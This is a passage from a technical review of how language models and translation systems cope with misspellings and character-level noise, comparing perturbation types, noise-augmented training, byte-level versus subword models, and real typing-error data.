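| 5% | 62% | 55% | 81% | 82% | 66% | 65% |
| 10% | 56% | 44% | 77% | 79% | 61% | 58% |
| 20% | 38% | 23% | 67% | 69% | 49% | 46% |
| 30% | 19% | 11% | 56% | 62% | 38% | 38% |

Keyboard typos did slightly more harm than swaps on the yes/no questions, but swaps did far more harm on maths. This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, who found swaps only about half as harmful as keyboard substitutions. A likely explanation is that swaps can change numbers, which a keyboard map covering only letters would leave alone. Among 237 cases in which a model had solved the clean problem, its answer became wrong 77% of the time when a swap hit a number and 33% when it didn't.

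Part of the loss on maths therefore comes from swaps that change the correct answer, such as one that turns 48 apples into 84, and not from a weakness of the models. This may also be why the loss persists in stronger models. On 100 maths problems with 10% of words changed, Llama-3.3-70B lost 1 point from keyboard typos and 13 from swaps. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, lost 4 points from typos and 15 from swaps with its reasoning mode off, and 9 and 23 with it on.

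The location of the damage also matters. In a further experiment on maths problems that contain an irrelevant sentence, swaps in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for swaps in an irrelevant stretch of the same length.

The paper attributes the losses to broken tokens rather than to the longer input they produce. Filler words such as "um" and "you know" support this, since they lengthened the questions but hardly affected accuracy. A stricter comparison, with inputs of equal length, gives weaker support. Llama-3.1-8B solved 64.2% of 500 maths problems with keyboard typos, 66.2% with neutral padding and 68.2% with swaps, so swaps did less harm than padding. In the main experiment, swaps at the same rate lowered the model's accuracy by 28 points, compared with 1 point here, which suggests that the two tests damaged the problems differently.

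One kind of perturbation can break more tokens than another and still lower the score less. Llama-3.3-70B solved 95% of the clean maths problems, 91% of those with imitated scanning errors and 79% of those with swaps, although the scanning errors broke more tokens. The paper attributes this to scanning errors leaving pieces that are common in the model's training data. Damaged numbers could also help explain the result.

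### How the disturbance travels through the layers

Broken tokens receive a large share of a model's attention, which determines how much information each token gets from the others. When 30% of the words contained swaps, broken tokens received 17% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B and 53% in Qwen3.5-9B. In the Llama model, the share was highest in the middle layers and near the end.

Suppressing this attention lowered accuracy further, by as much as 31 points on maths, apparently because the model needs the pieces to work out the word. The amount of attention the pieces receive is also a poor predictor of how much accuracy falls. In Llama-3.1-8B, broken tokens received less attention in maths problems than in yes/no questions, although accuracy fell much further on maths.

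*Lexical Perturbations* then tests whether the model fails because it attends to the wrong tokens or because the tokens it attends to have the wrong content. It runs four models on maths problems with swaps and restores the clean problem's attention pattern, its token vectors, or both.

- Clean attention alone made three of the four models significantly worse.
- Clean vectors alone significantly helped only one.
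- Both together recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models.

Restoring both nearly gives the model the clean problem, so the recovery is unsurprising. The failure of clean attention alone is more informative, because it shows that attending to the right place doesn't help if the number there is wrong.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared character edits with changes to whole words and tokens, mainly in GPT-2, a model from 2019. GPT-2 continued clean and perturbed versions of 300 passages, and the paper measured the edit distance between the two outputs as a share of the longer output. At a perturbation rate of 5%, the distance was 54% for random character substitutions, 51% for keyboard typos, 21% for random words and 13% for synonyms. The difference in units again makes character edits look worse than they are, because changing 5% of characters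 damages far more than 5% of words.

Character edits also left the layers' activity least similar to that for the clean text. This doesn't show that they changed the content most, because the similarity measure compares activity position by position. When an edit splits *doctor* into three tokens, every later word moves two places, so the measure no longer compares the same words. Chan and colleagues point out this problem. Wang and colleagues' study of scrambled words, described earlier, avoided it by comparing vectors for the same word.

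GPT-2's average prediction error per token unexpectedly fell from 7.21 to 6.73 as the share of replaced characters rose from 30% to 50%. In the early layers, character noise also reduced the number of independent directions in which the vectors varied, whereas random tokens raised it. Both results would make sense if badly damaged text breaks into a small set of recurring short pieces. In that case, a lower prediction error on noisy text would not show that the model understands it better.

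### What models gain and lose by reading bytes

Broken tokens are not a problem for a byte-level model, and CANINE's result suggests that reading small units helps. The evidence from the comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues is less clear. Of the 14 models they compared, ByT5 was the most robust to English spelling mistakes, losing 6% compared with an average of 14%. But it did slightly worse than average on keyboard slips and typos such as *doctro*, and its advantage on noise came from languages other than English.

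Every model in this comparison trained on the same number of tokens, but a byte holds much less text than a subword token, so ByT5 trained on 100 gigabytes of text while the others trained on between 216 and 477. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four subword models on equal amounts of text and found similar robustness, but they did not include ByT5. Its scores may therefore understate what a byte-level model can do with as much text as the others.

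They also tested BLT-1B, a byte-level model that other developers had trained. It lost 6% on noisy English questions, while Llama-3.2-1B, a subword model of similar size, lost 8%. The advantage is small, and the two models differ in much more than whether they process bytes or subwords.

Byte-level models need more tokens for the same text, which makes them less efficient to train. ByT5 needs 4.4 tokens for an average English word, whereas the subword tokenisers need between 1.1 and 1.8. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle, 2026) examines the reasons for this inefficiency. With the same architecture and amount of computation, a model that reads bytes processes only about a quarter as much text as one that reads subwords.

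To test how much this matters, researchers trained a byte-level model with 1.7 billion parameters. For the first 50,000 steps, they added up the vectors of each group of four neighbouring bytes, so the model could process four times as much text with the same compute. After they switched it to single bytes, it soon performed better than a model trained on single bytes from the start.

Byte-level models also lack the word-like units that a subword tokeniser supplies. During training, Gigant and colleagues marked where each subword began, and the model predicted text better even when tested without the marks. A larger table of input vectors, another feature of subword models, helped only slightly.

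Many recent byte-level models reduce computation by grouping bytes inside the model. BLT, for example, learns to split text into segments of varying length. A misspelling could change the segment boundaries, which might bring back a milder form of the problem that misspellings cause with subword tokens.

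## What training on each family achieves

Noise-augmented training nearly always helps with the kind of noise the model saw in training. It is much more useful if it also helps with other kinds, because users will make errors that the developer left out of the training data. However, training on one family can help with another, make no difference, or make the model worse.

In an early study, Heigold and colleagues trained a tagger, a model that labels each word with its word class and grammatical features, on clean English text. It got about 95% of the tags right on clean text, but only about 80% on text with swaps, inner scrambles or random replacements. Training on any one of these types of noise raised accuracy on that type to above 90% and hardly affected accuracy on clean text.

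Training on swaps improved performance on scrambles by about 10 points but slightly hurt it on random replacements. Training on random replacements helped with both swaps and scrambles. One possible reason is that a swap puts wrong letters in two positions, so a model that tolerates wrong letters can also tolerate a swap, whereas a model trained only on swaps has only seen words that still contain all their correct letters.

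German taggers did about equally well whether they were trained with 10%, 20% or 30% of characters replaced. Heigold and colleagues conclude that training on the wrong type of noise can do more harm than training on the wrong amount.

They also gave two German–English translation systems, one that read subword tokens and one that read characters, further training on a mixture of sentences. Half of the sentences were clean, 20% had swaps, 20% had random replacements and 10% had scrambled words. The table gives the systems' BLEU scores.

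| Test text | Subwords, before | Subwords, after | Characters, before | Characters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.6 | 30.4 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| Swaps (5%) | 19.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 |
| Random replacements (5%) | 16.1 | 22.5 | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| Inner scrambles | 3.6 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 20.0 |

The training lowered the subword system's score on clean text by 1.2 points and the character system's by almost nothing. The two systems gained similar amounts on swaps and replacements, but the character system gained more than twice as much on scrambles. A long word breaks into different subword tokens almost every time a program scrambles it, so the subword system had little chance to learn those tokens.

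### Why scrambles do not prepare a model for typos

Belinkov and Bisk trained a separate translation model on each kind of noise and tested it on all the other kinds. They replaced the whole training text with one fixed noisy copy, so these models saw no clean sentences in training. The table gives BLEU scores for French.

| Training text | Clean | Neighbour swap | Inner scramble | Full scramble | Keyboard typo | Natural errors |
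|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Neighbour swap | 39.0 | 42.6 | 33.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Inner scramble | 42.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 18.2 |
| Full scramble | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.1 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typo | 38.5 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Full scramble and keyboard | 39.2 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
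| Full scramble, keyboard and natural | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on severe transpositions prepares a model for milder ones, but not the other way round. The model trained on full scrambles scored about 39 on every kind of transposition, while the model trained on swaps scored only 2.7 on full scrambles.

Training on transposition did not improve robustness to substitution, or the reverse. The model trained on full scrambles scored 39.5 on swaps but only 3.1 on keyboard typos, less than half the score of the model trained on clean text, so the training had made it more fragile to typos. Training on keyboard typos did not change the score on swaps. The pattern was the same in German and Czech, where models trained on full scrambles scored 33.4 and 23.3 on swaps and 3.0 and 3.7 on keyboard typos.

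Belinkov and Bisk looked for the cause in the network's filters. Each of the 1,000 filters covers six neighbouring characters and has a separate set of weights for each position. A filter with the same weights at all six positions adds the characters up regardless of their order. The weights varied much less from position to position after training on full scrambles than after training on keyboard typos or natural errors. Training on scrambles had turned the network into something close to the letter-averaging model described earlier, which scored 4.3 on keyboard typos. A model that recognises a word only by its set of letters can't use their order to identify the word when one letter is wrong.

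Training on a mixture of noises solves much of this problem. Belinkov and Bisk trained a model on sentences with either full scrambles or keyboard typos, chosen at random for each sentence, and it scored at least 38 on all four synthetic noises. The same weights had to handle both noises. In the model trained on all three noises, the variation in the weights lay between the extremes.

Training on noise lowered scores on clean text by amounts ranging from 0.1 points for inner scrambles to 13.8 for natural errors. The mixture of all three noises lowered them by 5.6 points. The drop for natural errors was probably so large because of how the program inserted them. It replaced a word with a recorded misspelling whenever it had one, as it did for about 40% of the words in the French training text, so the model almost never saw those words spelt correctly.

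Training on synthetic noise barely improved translation of text with natural errors, raising the French score by at most 1.3 points. Correcting the spelling before translation worked better in two of the three languages. Belinkov and Bisk ran misspelt text through Google's spelling checker, always accepted the first suggestion, and translated the result with Google Translate. The score rose from 16.7 to 21.4 for French and from 18.6 to 25.0 for German, but fell from 12.3 to 11.2 for Czech, where the checker often offered a long list of word forms. The corrected French text still scored less than half as much as clean text.

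### A mixture of all four families

None of these experiments trained on deletion or insertion. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) added both in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. They left 60% of the words clean and applied each of the four families to 10%. At that rate, an average of 2.4 of the six words in "The service was friendly and quick" would be edited. Each edited word gets one edit at a random position, and the program draws new edits in every pass through the training text.

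The models were tested only on natural misspellings, which were inserted into clean sentences. The French and German misspellings came from corrections made on Wikipedia, and the Czech ones from corrected essays. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English. No test set has 100% of its words misspelled, because many words have no recorded misspelling.

| From | Words misspelt | Trained on clean text | Trained on the mixture | Change |
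|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 | −0.7 |
| German | 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 | +0.2 |
| German | 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 | +3.4 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 | +10.9 |
| French | 0% | 39.6 | 39.9 | +0.3 |
| French | 3.3% | 37.3 | 38.5 | +1.2 |
| French | 13.5% | 30.5 | 34.1 | +3.6 |
| French | 53.7% | 11.5 | 19.4 | +8.0 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.5 | 27.1 | −0.4 |
| Czech | 1.6% | 26.6 | 26.5 | −0.1 |
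| Czech | 6.1% | 24.3 | 24.9 | +0.6 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.6 | 18.9 | +2.3 |

At the highest error rate, training on the mixture recovered half of the points lost to misspellings in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. So training on random edits can prepare a model for errors that people make, although much of the loss remains.

Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often users misspell words. In German, it lowers the score on clean text but raises it once roughly 2% of the words are misspelt, assuming the change is linear between the first two rows. At the 5% to 6% that Kukich reports for typed telephone conversations, the gain would be between one and two points. On news wire, with one error in 2,000 words, a developer could expect no benefit. However, the changes on clean text are all smaller than one point and go in both directions, so some may be due to chance.

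### Which family did the work

Karpukhin and colleagues then trained German models on one family at a time, and on mixtures with one family left out. They tested each model at the highest rate of natural errors. At that rate, the model trained on clean text scored 12.5 and the model trained on the full mixture scored 23.3.

| Family | Only this family | Change from clean training | All but this family | Change from full mixture |
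|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.4 | +4.9 | 15.0 | −8.4 |
| Insertion | 15.0 | +2.5 | 18.8 | −4.5 |
| Substitution | 12.0 | −0.5 | 20.2 | −3.1 |
| Neighbour swap | 14.0 | +1.6 | 23.1 | −0.3 |

Deletion was the most useful family, both on its own and in the mixture of all four, and French and Czech showed the same trend. Transposition helped a little on its own but added almost nothing to the other three. Substitution did not help on its own, but removing it from the mixture lowered performance by three points. A developer who had tested each family separately would have dropped substitution and kept transposition, which is the wrong choice on these figures.

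The full mixture changed 40% of the words, while a single family changed 10%, so the mixture may have beaten deletion alone because it contained more noise, more variety or both. A run with deletions in 40% of the words would have separated the effect of amount from that of variety. Karpukhin and colleagues don't say whether the mixtures with three families changed 40% of the words or 30%.

However, the amount of noise can't explain the gap between deletion and swaps, because leaving out either one should reduce the total by a similar amount. Swaps were at a disadvantage because the program never moved a word's first or last letter. It couldn't make swaps in words of three letters or fewer, so swap noise reached fewer words than the other three types.

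Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletion and insertion help because they change the distances between letters. The network recognises words by patterns of neighbouring characters, and these edits train it to recognise the patterns in unexpected places. This is consistent with both families ranking above swaps, but it doesn't explain why insertion helped only about half as much as deletion, since both move the later letters equally far.

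Another explanation is that training on deletions was partly practice for the test, since omitted letters made up about a third of the natural German errors that Belinkov and Bisk examined. To tell the two explanations apart, one could remove the omissions from the test and see whether deletion still came first. Training a subword model on the same mixtures would also help, because such a model doesn't rely on character patterns in this way.

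Karpukhin and colleagues also credit deletion and insertion for their success where Belinkov and Bisk had failed. Unlike Belinkov and Bisk, they also included clean text in training and drew new noise in every pass. But the mixture without deletion did both and scored only 2.5 points above the model trained on clean text alone, so deletion seems to account for most of the improvement in German.

### Typos are only part of informal writing

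Training on the same mixture made no clear difference when Karpukhin and colleagues translated Reddit posts with no added errors. The BLEU score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French-to-English translation and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English-to-French.

Karpukhin and colleagues point out that these posts contain few misspellings in the usual sense and are difficult more because of new words, names, unusual grammar and emoticons. Many of the nonstandard spellings are also far from the dictionary form. For example, French speakers shorten *catholique* to *catho*, which takes five deletions, but the training made at most one edit per word. The researchers call the result preliminary because they tried few kinds of noise.

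Noise training worked better on a task closer to typing, in which a model picks out details such as a destination or a hotel's name from a request. *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on requests with randomly added, deleted and replaced characters, and tested it on requests with typos that people had written. On these, the training raised the model's F1, which combines the share of the details it finds with the share of its finds that are correct, from 64.3 to 76.3. F1 on clean requests did not fall, going from 95.8 to 96.0.

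Treating each noisy copy as another training example with the original labels gave the best result. Requiring the model to give each copy and its original similar output probabilities raised F1 on typos to 73.7, and requiring similar internal vectors raised it to 71.9.

Liu and colleagues also tried deleting whole words in training, but this hardly helped with typos (F1 of 65.4). Training on character edits helped somewhat with larger changes, raising F1 by 2.0 points on speech recognition errors and 2.2 on simplified requests, but F1 fell slightly on paraphrases.

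### How RETVec learns to ignore misspellings

In these experiments, a model learned to handle misspellings while it learned its main task. For RETVec, Bursztein and colleagues instead trained a small network on misspelt words first. Other developers can then use the vectors it produces in models that never train on misspelt text.

They started with 88.8 million distinct words from 157 languages and added 10% random strings. For each item, they made 20 versions, 16 of them perturbed. The program worked as follows:

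1. Pick a target between 0% and 25% of the word's length.
2. Pick one of the four families and apply one of its perturbations.
3. Repeat until the word reaches its target, with at most four edits.

*Friendly* could receive up to two edits and *recommendations* up to three. A word needs at least 16 letters to reach the maximum of four.

The network trained on batches that always contained two versions of each word. A loss function penalised it when two versions of the same word had dissimilar vectors, and when two different words had similar ones. Let *s* be the similarity between two versions of a word, and *t* its similarity to a different word. With Bursztein and colleagues' settings, the penalty for the word is

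¼ log(1 + Σ *e*<sup>−4(*s* − 0.5)</sup>) + ¹⁄₄₀ log(1 + Σ *e*<sup>40(*t* − 0.5)</sup>),

where the first sum covers the other versions of the word and the second covers the different words in the batch.

If *friendly* and *freindly* have a similarity of 0.3, the first term is 0.29. It falls to 0.05 if training raises the similarity to 0.9. A different word adds 0.10 through the second term if its similarity to *friendly* is 0.6, but almost nothing if it is 0.4. Because the second term rises steeply around 0.5, training strongly pushes the similarity between different words below that level.

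The two aims conflict when a misspelling is itself a word. Swapping two adjacent letters turns *from* into *form*, so the training pulls *form* towards *from* as a misspelling and pushes it away as a separate word. The vector for a single word contains no context, so the model that receives the vectors has to use the surrounding words to distinguish the two.

Matching misspellings better didn't necessarily make the vectors more useful. A larger network roughly halved the loss, but models using its vectors classified 92.5% of clean Amazon reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for models using the small network's vectors. Bursztein and colleagues also tried randomly blanking character positions inside the network during training. Blanking an average of one of the 16 positions raised accuracy on these reviews from 92.4% to 92.9%, while blanking four lowered it to 91.8%.

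### How much of RETVec's robustness comes from training

RETVec's character encoder contributes to its robustness even without training. To measure this contribution, Bursztein and colleagues tested the encoder with and without the small network and compared both versions with SentencePiece, a common subword tokeniser. They trained news-topic classifiers on clean text and tested them on text in which each misspelt word had one random typo of one or two characters. The table gives the average accuracy of three types of classifier on AG-News.

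| Words misspelt | SentencePiece | Encoder alone | Full RETVec |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| 20% | 89.9% | 89.6% | 91.6% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 85.5% | 89.9% |
| 100% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 81.2% |

When every word was misspelt, full RETVec was 29.7 points more accurate than SentencePiece. The encoder accounts for 17.0 of these points and the trained network for 12.7. Noise training doesn't explain all of the network's share, because the network also improves accuracy on clean text by 1.6 points.

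With 20% of the words misspelt, the full system was 2.0 points ahead of the encoder alone, but it was already 1.6 points ahead on clean text. The additional protection against typos therefore accounted for only about 0.4 points of the lead. That contribution grew to 2.8 points with half the words misspelt and to 11.1 with all of them misspelt.

The encoder's share of the gain also depends on the task. On MASSIVE, a set of short requests in 51 languages, the encoder added 2.9 points when every word was misspelt, while the network added 11.0. Full RETVec classified 43.5% of these misspelt requests correctly, down from 73.2% on clean text. A request has about six words, so the classifier has little text to work with.

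Training removed most of the damage from neighbour swaps and also helped with insertions. Deletion remained the hardest type of typo, although the training data included it. Karpukhin and colleagues found that deletion was the most useful noise to train on. The two findings are compatible, since a model can benefit a great deal from training on deletions and still handle them less well than other edits.

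Full RETVec doesn't lower clean accuracy in the news-topic test, but it lowers it slightly in a larger model. Bursztein and colleagues trained three versions of BERT from scratch and tested them on the GLUE language tasks. The average score was 79.6 with SentencePiece, 79.4 with the encoder alone and 79.1 with full RETVec. The trained network made these larger models clearly more robust only when more than half the words had typos, so Bursztein and colleagues recommend the encoder alone for training large models.

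### Chosen edits and spam

Noise training added almost no robustness against edits chosen by an attacker. Bursztein and colleagues attacked small BERT classifiers with TextBugger, DeepWordBug and the search by Pruthi and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 news items.

| Attack | SentencePiece | Encoder alone | Full RETVec |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 93.0% | 93.7% |
| TextBugger | 2.8% | 30.8% | 30.1% |
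| DeepWordBug | 3.7% | 38.9% | 40.5% |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.2% | 84.6% |

The choice of encoder affected the classifier's accuracy under attack far more than training on typos did. Averaged over the three attacks, the classifier was 24.8 points more accurate with the encoder alone than with SentencePiece, and the trained network added another 1.1 points.

How much RETVec's network helps against attacks depends on the classifier. It helped more with a convolutional classifier, which kept 45.0% accuracy under DeepWordBug with full RETVec and 37.7% with the encoder alone.

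Google also tested full RETVec in a version of its spam filter. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.8% of legitimate messages, replacing SentencePiece raised the share of spam caught by about half a percentage point. The old version missed so little spam that this gain amounted to 38% of what it had let through. The filter's delay also fell by 30%. Spammers misspell words on purpose, so this is a more realistic test than random typos. The test doesn't show how much the noise training contributed, because Google replaced the whole component at once.

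### Noise training in large language models

The most recent training runs, by Tao and colleagues in 2026, gave less favourable results on clean text. They trained two Qwen2.5 models to sort news by topic and film reviews by sentiment. One version of each model trained on clean inputs, and the other on a mix of clean inputs and inputs with random character substitutions. Training adjusted all the parameters of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only about 0.5% of those in the 7-billion-parameter model. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy after clean training, followed by the accuracy after noisy training.

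| Model and task | Clean text | 10% of characters | 20% of characters | 30% of characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, topics | 67% → 68% | 67% → 69% | 62% → 67% | 46% → 59% |
| 1.5B, sentiment | 90% → 87% | 79% → 77% | 71% → 68% | 57% → 62% |
| 7B, topics | 76% → 72% | 76% → 73% | 76% → 71% | 61% → 66% |
| 7B, sentiment | 91% → 91% | 83% → 88% | 71% → 77% | 55% → 74% |

Tao and colleagues' claim that noise training preserved clean accuracy holds for only two of the four runs. In the other two, accuracy on clean text fell by 3 and 4 points. Those models were also worse at every noise level up to 20% and did better only at 30%.

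A rate of 30% per character damages about 83% of five-letter words. In the RobTest experiment described earlier, people judged that only about a quarter of the texts that fooled a model at this rate kept their label and meaning. The largest gains therefore came on text that people often can't read reliably either. The 7B sentiment model is the exception, with a gain of 5 points at 10%. Some accuracies rise slightly as the noise increases, so small differences may be due to chance.

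Further training can also reduce a model's accuracy on its task to nearly zero, as happened when Tao and colleagues updated the last four layers of already trained models using noisy text. Lowering the learning rate tenfold, which makes each adjustment smaller, prevented this but gained only 5 to 8 points on noisy film reviews. Models that were already fairly robust didn't improve.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar relationship across kinds of noise in older models such as BERT. They added perturbed copies to the training text and measured the gain on the same perturbation. The gains were largest for perturbations that a model could easily learn to detect, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.85 on three collections of text. These perturbations also did the most damage before training, so there was more accuracy to regain. Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain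 the gains. They did not measure how the training affected accuracy on clean text or test whether the gains carried over to other perturbations.

Tao and colleagues' experiments give mixed results on transfer. In a test with BERT as a sentence-embedding model, the model kept 52% of its clean-text score when 10% of characters were replaced, and 59% after training on character noise. This training helped only with character noise and slightly lowered the score on clean text. Training on a mixture of character, keyboard and word noise protected equally well against character noise and kept the model robust to missing words.

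Training large language models on word noise seemed to help with character noise too. Tao and colleagues measured how far noise shifted the models' next-token probabilities, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. With 10% of characters replaced, the average shift fell from 0.30 before training to 0.17 after, whether the models were trained on character noise or word noise.

Models are unlikely to learn as much about misspellings from missing words as from misspellings themselves, especially since word deletion hardly helped in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The two averages also come from different groups, with nine models trained on character noise and six on word noise. Alternatively, further training of any kind may make the probabilities more stable. The same amount of training on clean text would show whether the noise was necessary, but the published comparison uses only the models before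 training as a baseline. A smaller shift in probabilities also doesn't guarantee more correct answers.

Training made the models differ more in how they responded to character noise. The disagreement measure from the previous section rose from 4.9% to about 12%, so a gain measured on one model may not appear in another after the same training.

### Subwords and bytes after the same training

If broken tokens cause much of the damage, a subword model might benefit less from noise training than a byte-level model. Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*. They converted the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 into a byte-level model, then trained both versions for ten passes on perturbed HellaSwag questions. For each question, the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short passage, so guessing scores 25%.

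| Test text | Family | Subwords, before | Subwords, after | Bytes, before | Bytes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | | 73.8% | 71.9% | 72.9% | 73.6% |
| Dropped characters | Deletion | 52.0% | 59.3% | 52.3% | 58.3% |
| Repeated characters | Insertion | 49.1% | 58.6% | 48.7% | 56.4% |
| Spaced-out letters | Insertion | 46.6% | 46.6% | 48.8% | 56.1% |
| Random capitals | Substitution | 53.8% | 57.6% | 51.8% | 56.4% |
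| All capitals | Substitution | 69.1% | 64.1% | 64.8% | 67.7% |

After training, the byte-level model averaged 59.0% over the five perturbations and the subword model 57.2%. Bao and colleagues conclude that the byte-level model adapts better to noise, but its lead comes entirely from spaced-out letters, on which the subword model learned nothing in ten passes. Without that perturbation, the subword model is slightly ahead, at 59.9% to 59.7%. It also gained more on dropped and repeated characters, the two kinds of noise that most resemble ordinary typos.

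The byte-level model has a clearer advantage in the side effects of training. It gained 0.7 points on clean text, while the subword model lost 1.9 and became worse at handling capital letters. The comparison doesn't test transpositions. It also doesn't measure transfer between families, because each model was tested on the same kinds of noise it was trained on.

A second byte-level version, which also produces its answers in bytes, scored 51.7% on dropped characters after training. The version in the table, which reads bytes but produces subword tokens, scored 58.3%. The second version did better on random capitals, scoring 60.7%. Reading bytes therefore doesn't by itself determine how much a model gains from noise training.

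Bao and colleagues also looked for the cause of the byte-level model's remaining errors. The model groups bytes into segments, and it had learned to end nearly every segment just before a space. Extra or missing spaces therefore disrupted the segments, much as a misspelling breaks up a subword token. Training the boundary-setting part of the model on text without spaces raised accuracy on dropped characters from 52.3% to 54.0% but lowered accuracy on clean text by 0.3 points.

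They also tried penalising boundaries at spaces directly. This reduced the accuracy gap between clean and noisy text from 19.6 to 14.5 points, the smallest of any version in that comparison, but only because clean accuracy fell so much, from 72.9% to 58.5%. Accuracy was also lower on all five perturbations.

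## How well the four families match real spelling errors

Researchers call a misspelling like *hte* a typographical error, or slip, because the writer knows how to spell *the*. They call one like *definately* a cognitive error, or error of knowledge, because the writer usually believes it is correct. The four families don't separate these two kinds of error, because they only describe how a misspelling differs from the correct word. For example, *tomorow* is a deletion whether the writer missed a key or didn't know the word has a double *r*.

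The cause still matters to a developer, because slips and errors of knowledge tend to affect different letters. Baba and Suzuki (2012), in *How Are Spelling Errors Generated and Corrected?*, compared errors that people correct while typing with errors that stay in the text. They paid online workers to write about photos and logged every keystroke. They then used the backspaces to automatically recover the spelling before and after each correction, which gave 44,104 pairs in English. For uncorrected errors, they took 10,608 pairs from two lists of common misspellings.

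| | Corrected while typing | Left in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Most common family | substitution | deletion |
| Usual position | start or end of the word | middle |
| One vowel for another (*visable*) | about as common as one consonant for another | far more common |
| Missing half of a double letter (*tomorow*) | no more common than other omissions | more common |

The comparison is rough because the lists include each misspelling once, however often people make it, and come from different writers. Both sets also leave out misspellings more than two edits from the correct word.

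People often substitute a letter that comes later in the word, as in *puclic* for *public*. The usual keyboard simulation never produces this error because it only substitutes neighbouring keys, and *c* is not next to *b* on the keyboard.

### The mix of slips in typing records

Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, recorded 168,960 volunteers copying 15 English sentences each. They analysed the types of error for 783 of the volunteers and counted errors that the typists later corrected. The table gives the error rates.

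| Typists | Substitution | Omission | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.65% | 0.80% | 0.67% |
| Fastest tenth | 0.84% | 0.49% | 0.50% |
| Slowest tenth | 3.72% | 1.29% | 0.80% |

Substitutions made up 53% of these errors, omissions 26% and insertions 21%. The software had no category for transpositions, so any swaps were counted in the other three. Because the participants copied text from the screen, the errors were mostly slips.

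The mix of error types depends on who is typing. Substitutions accounted for 46% of the errors among the fastest typists and 64% among the slowest. Dhakal and colleagues also cite older studies of typewriter use, in which professional typists made more insertions and omissions than substitutions, while novices made more substitutions.

None of these mixes resembles the one a program produces by drawing every possible edit with equal probability. More than half of the possible edits are insertions, as shown earlier for *letter*, but insertions were the rarest of the three error types in this study.

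Most participants corrected most of their mistakes, leaving an average error rate of 1.17%. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, Palin, Feit and colleagues ran a similar copying study with 37,370 volunteers and found a rate of 2.3%. A developer whose users write on phones may therefore need a higher perturbation rate.

### Why a phonetic error can take several edits

Copying studies provide little evidence about errors people make because they don't know how to spell a word. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 natural errors from their German data, which came partly from language learners. They classed 34% as phonetic, where the writer spelled the word as it sounds, and 32% as omissions. With so few examples, the true phonetic share could be from about 19% to 49%.

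The two categories overlap because one describes the cause of an error and the other describes the operation. *Trozdem* for *trotzdem* (nevertheless) counts as phonetic, since *z* and *tz* sound the same, but it is also a deletion of one letter. *Tud* for *Tut* is a single substitution. A program that substitutes random letters can produce it, but only as one of 75 possibilities. A program that substitutes neighbouring keys can't, because *d* is not next to *t*.

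Other phonetic errors take several edits because sounds and letters don't correspond one to one. In *enough*, two letters stand for the final *f* sound and two for the vowel before it. Writing *enuf* replaces each pair with one letter, which takes two deletions and a substitution. The German sample includes *Temer* for *Thema* (topic), which sounds similar but is three edits away. Belinkov and Bisk list it under other errors.

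Their French and Czech data also contain errors that random edits rarely imitate. Most errors in the French corrections were wrong accents, wrong verb forms and confusions between words that sound the same. The Czech errors, from essays by non-native speakers, included wrong word endings and confusions between similar consonants, such as *z* and *s*. Many of these errors change only a few letters, but which letters change depends on the writer's knowledge of the language.

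### A generator that imitates typing

MulTypo, the generator by Zhao and colleagues, imitates slips on physical keyboards in 12 languages. It uses a separate layout for each language and restricts three of the four operations:

- Substitution replaces a letter with the key directly to its left or right.
- Insertion adds one of these keys after the correct letter.

- Transposition swaps two adjacent letters, but only if different hands type them.

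The last rule reflects the idea that swaps happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. In the standard ten-finger method, the left hand types the *f*, *r*, *e* and *d* of *friendly* and the right hand types the *i*, *n*, *l* and *y*. MulTypo can therefore produce *freindly* but not *friendyl*. But many people don't type this way. In the study by Dhakal and colleagues, fewer than half of the participants said they used nine or ten fingers.

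MulTypo makes an insertion 15.25% of the time and a deletion, substitution or transposition 28.25% of the time each. Excluding transpositions, 39% of its edits are substitutions, 39% are deletions and 21% are insertions. The share of insertions matches the typing records, but substitutions are too rare and deletions too common.

The generator is more likely to change long words, and letters towards the end of a word. It never changes the first letter, and the last is twice as likely to change as the second. These positions match neither of Baba and Suzuki's collections, since the errors people corrected were common at the start of words and the errors they left uncorrected were mostly in the middle.

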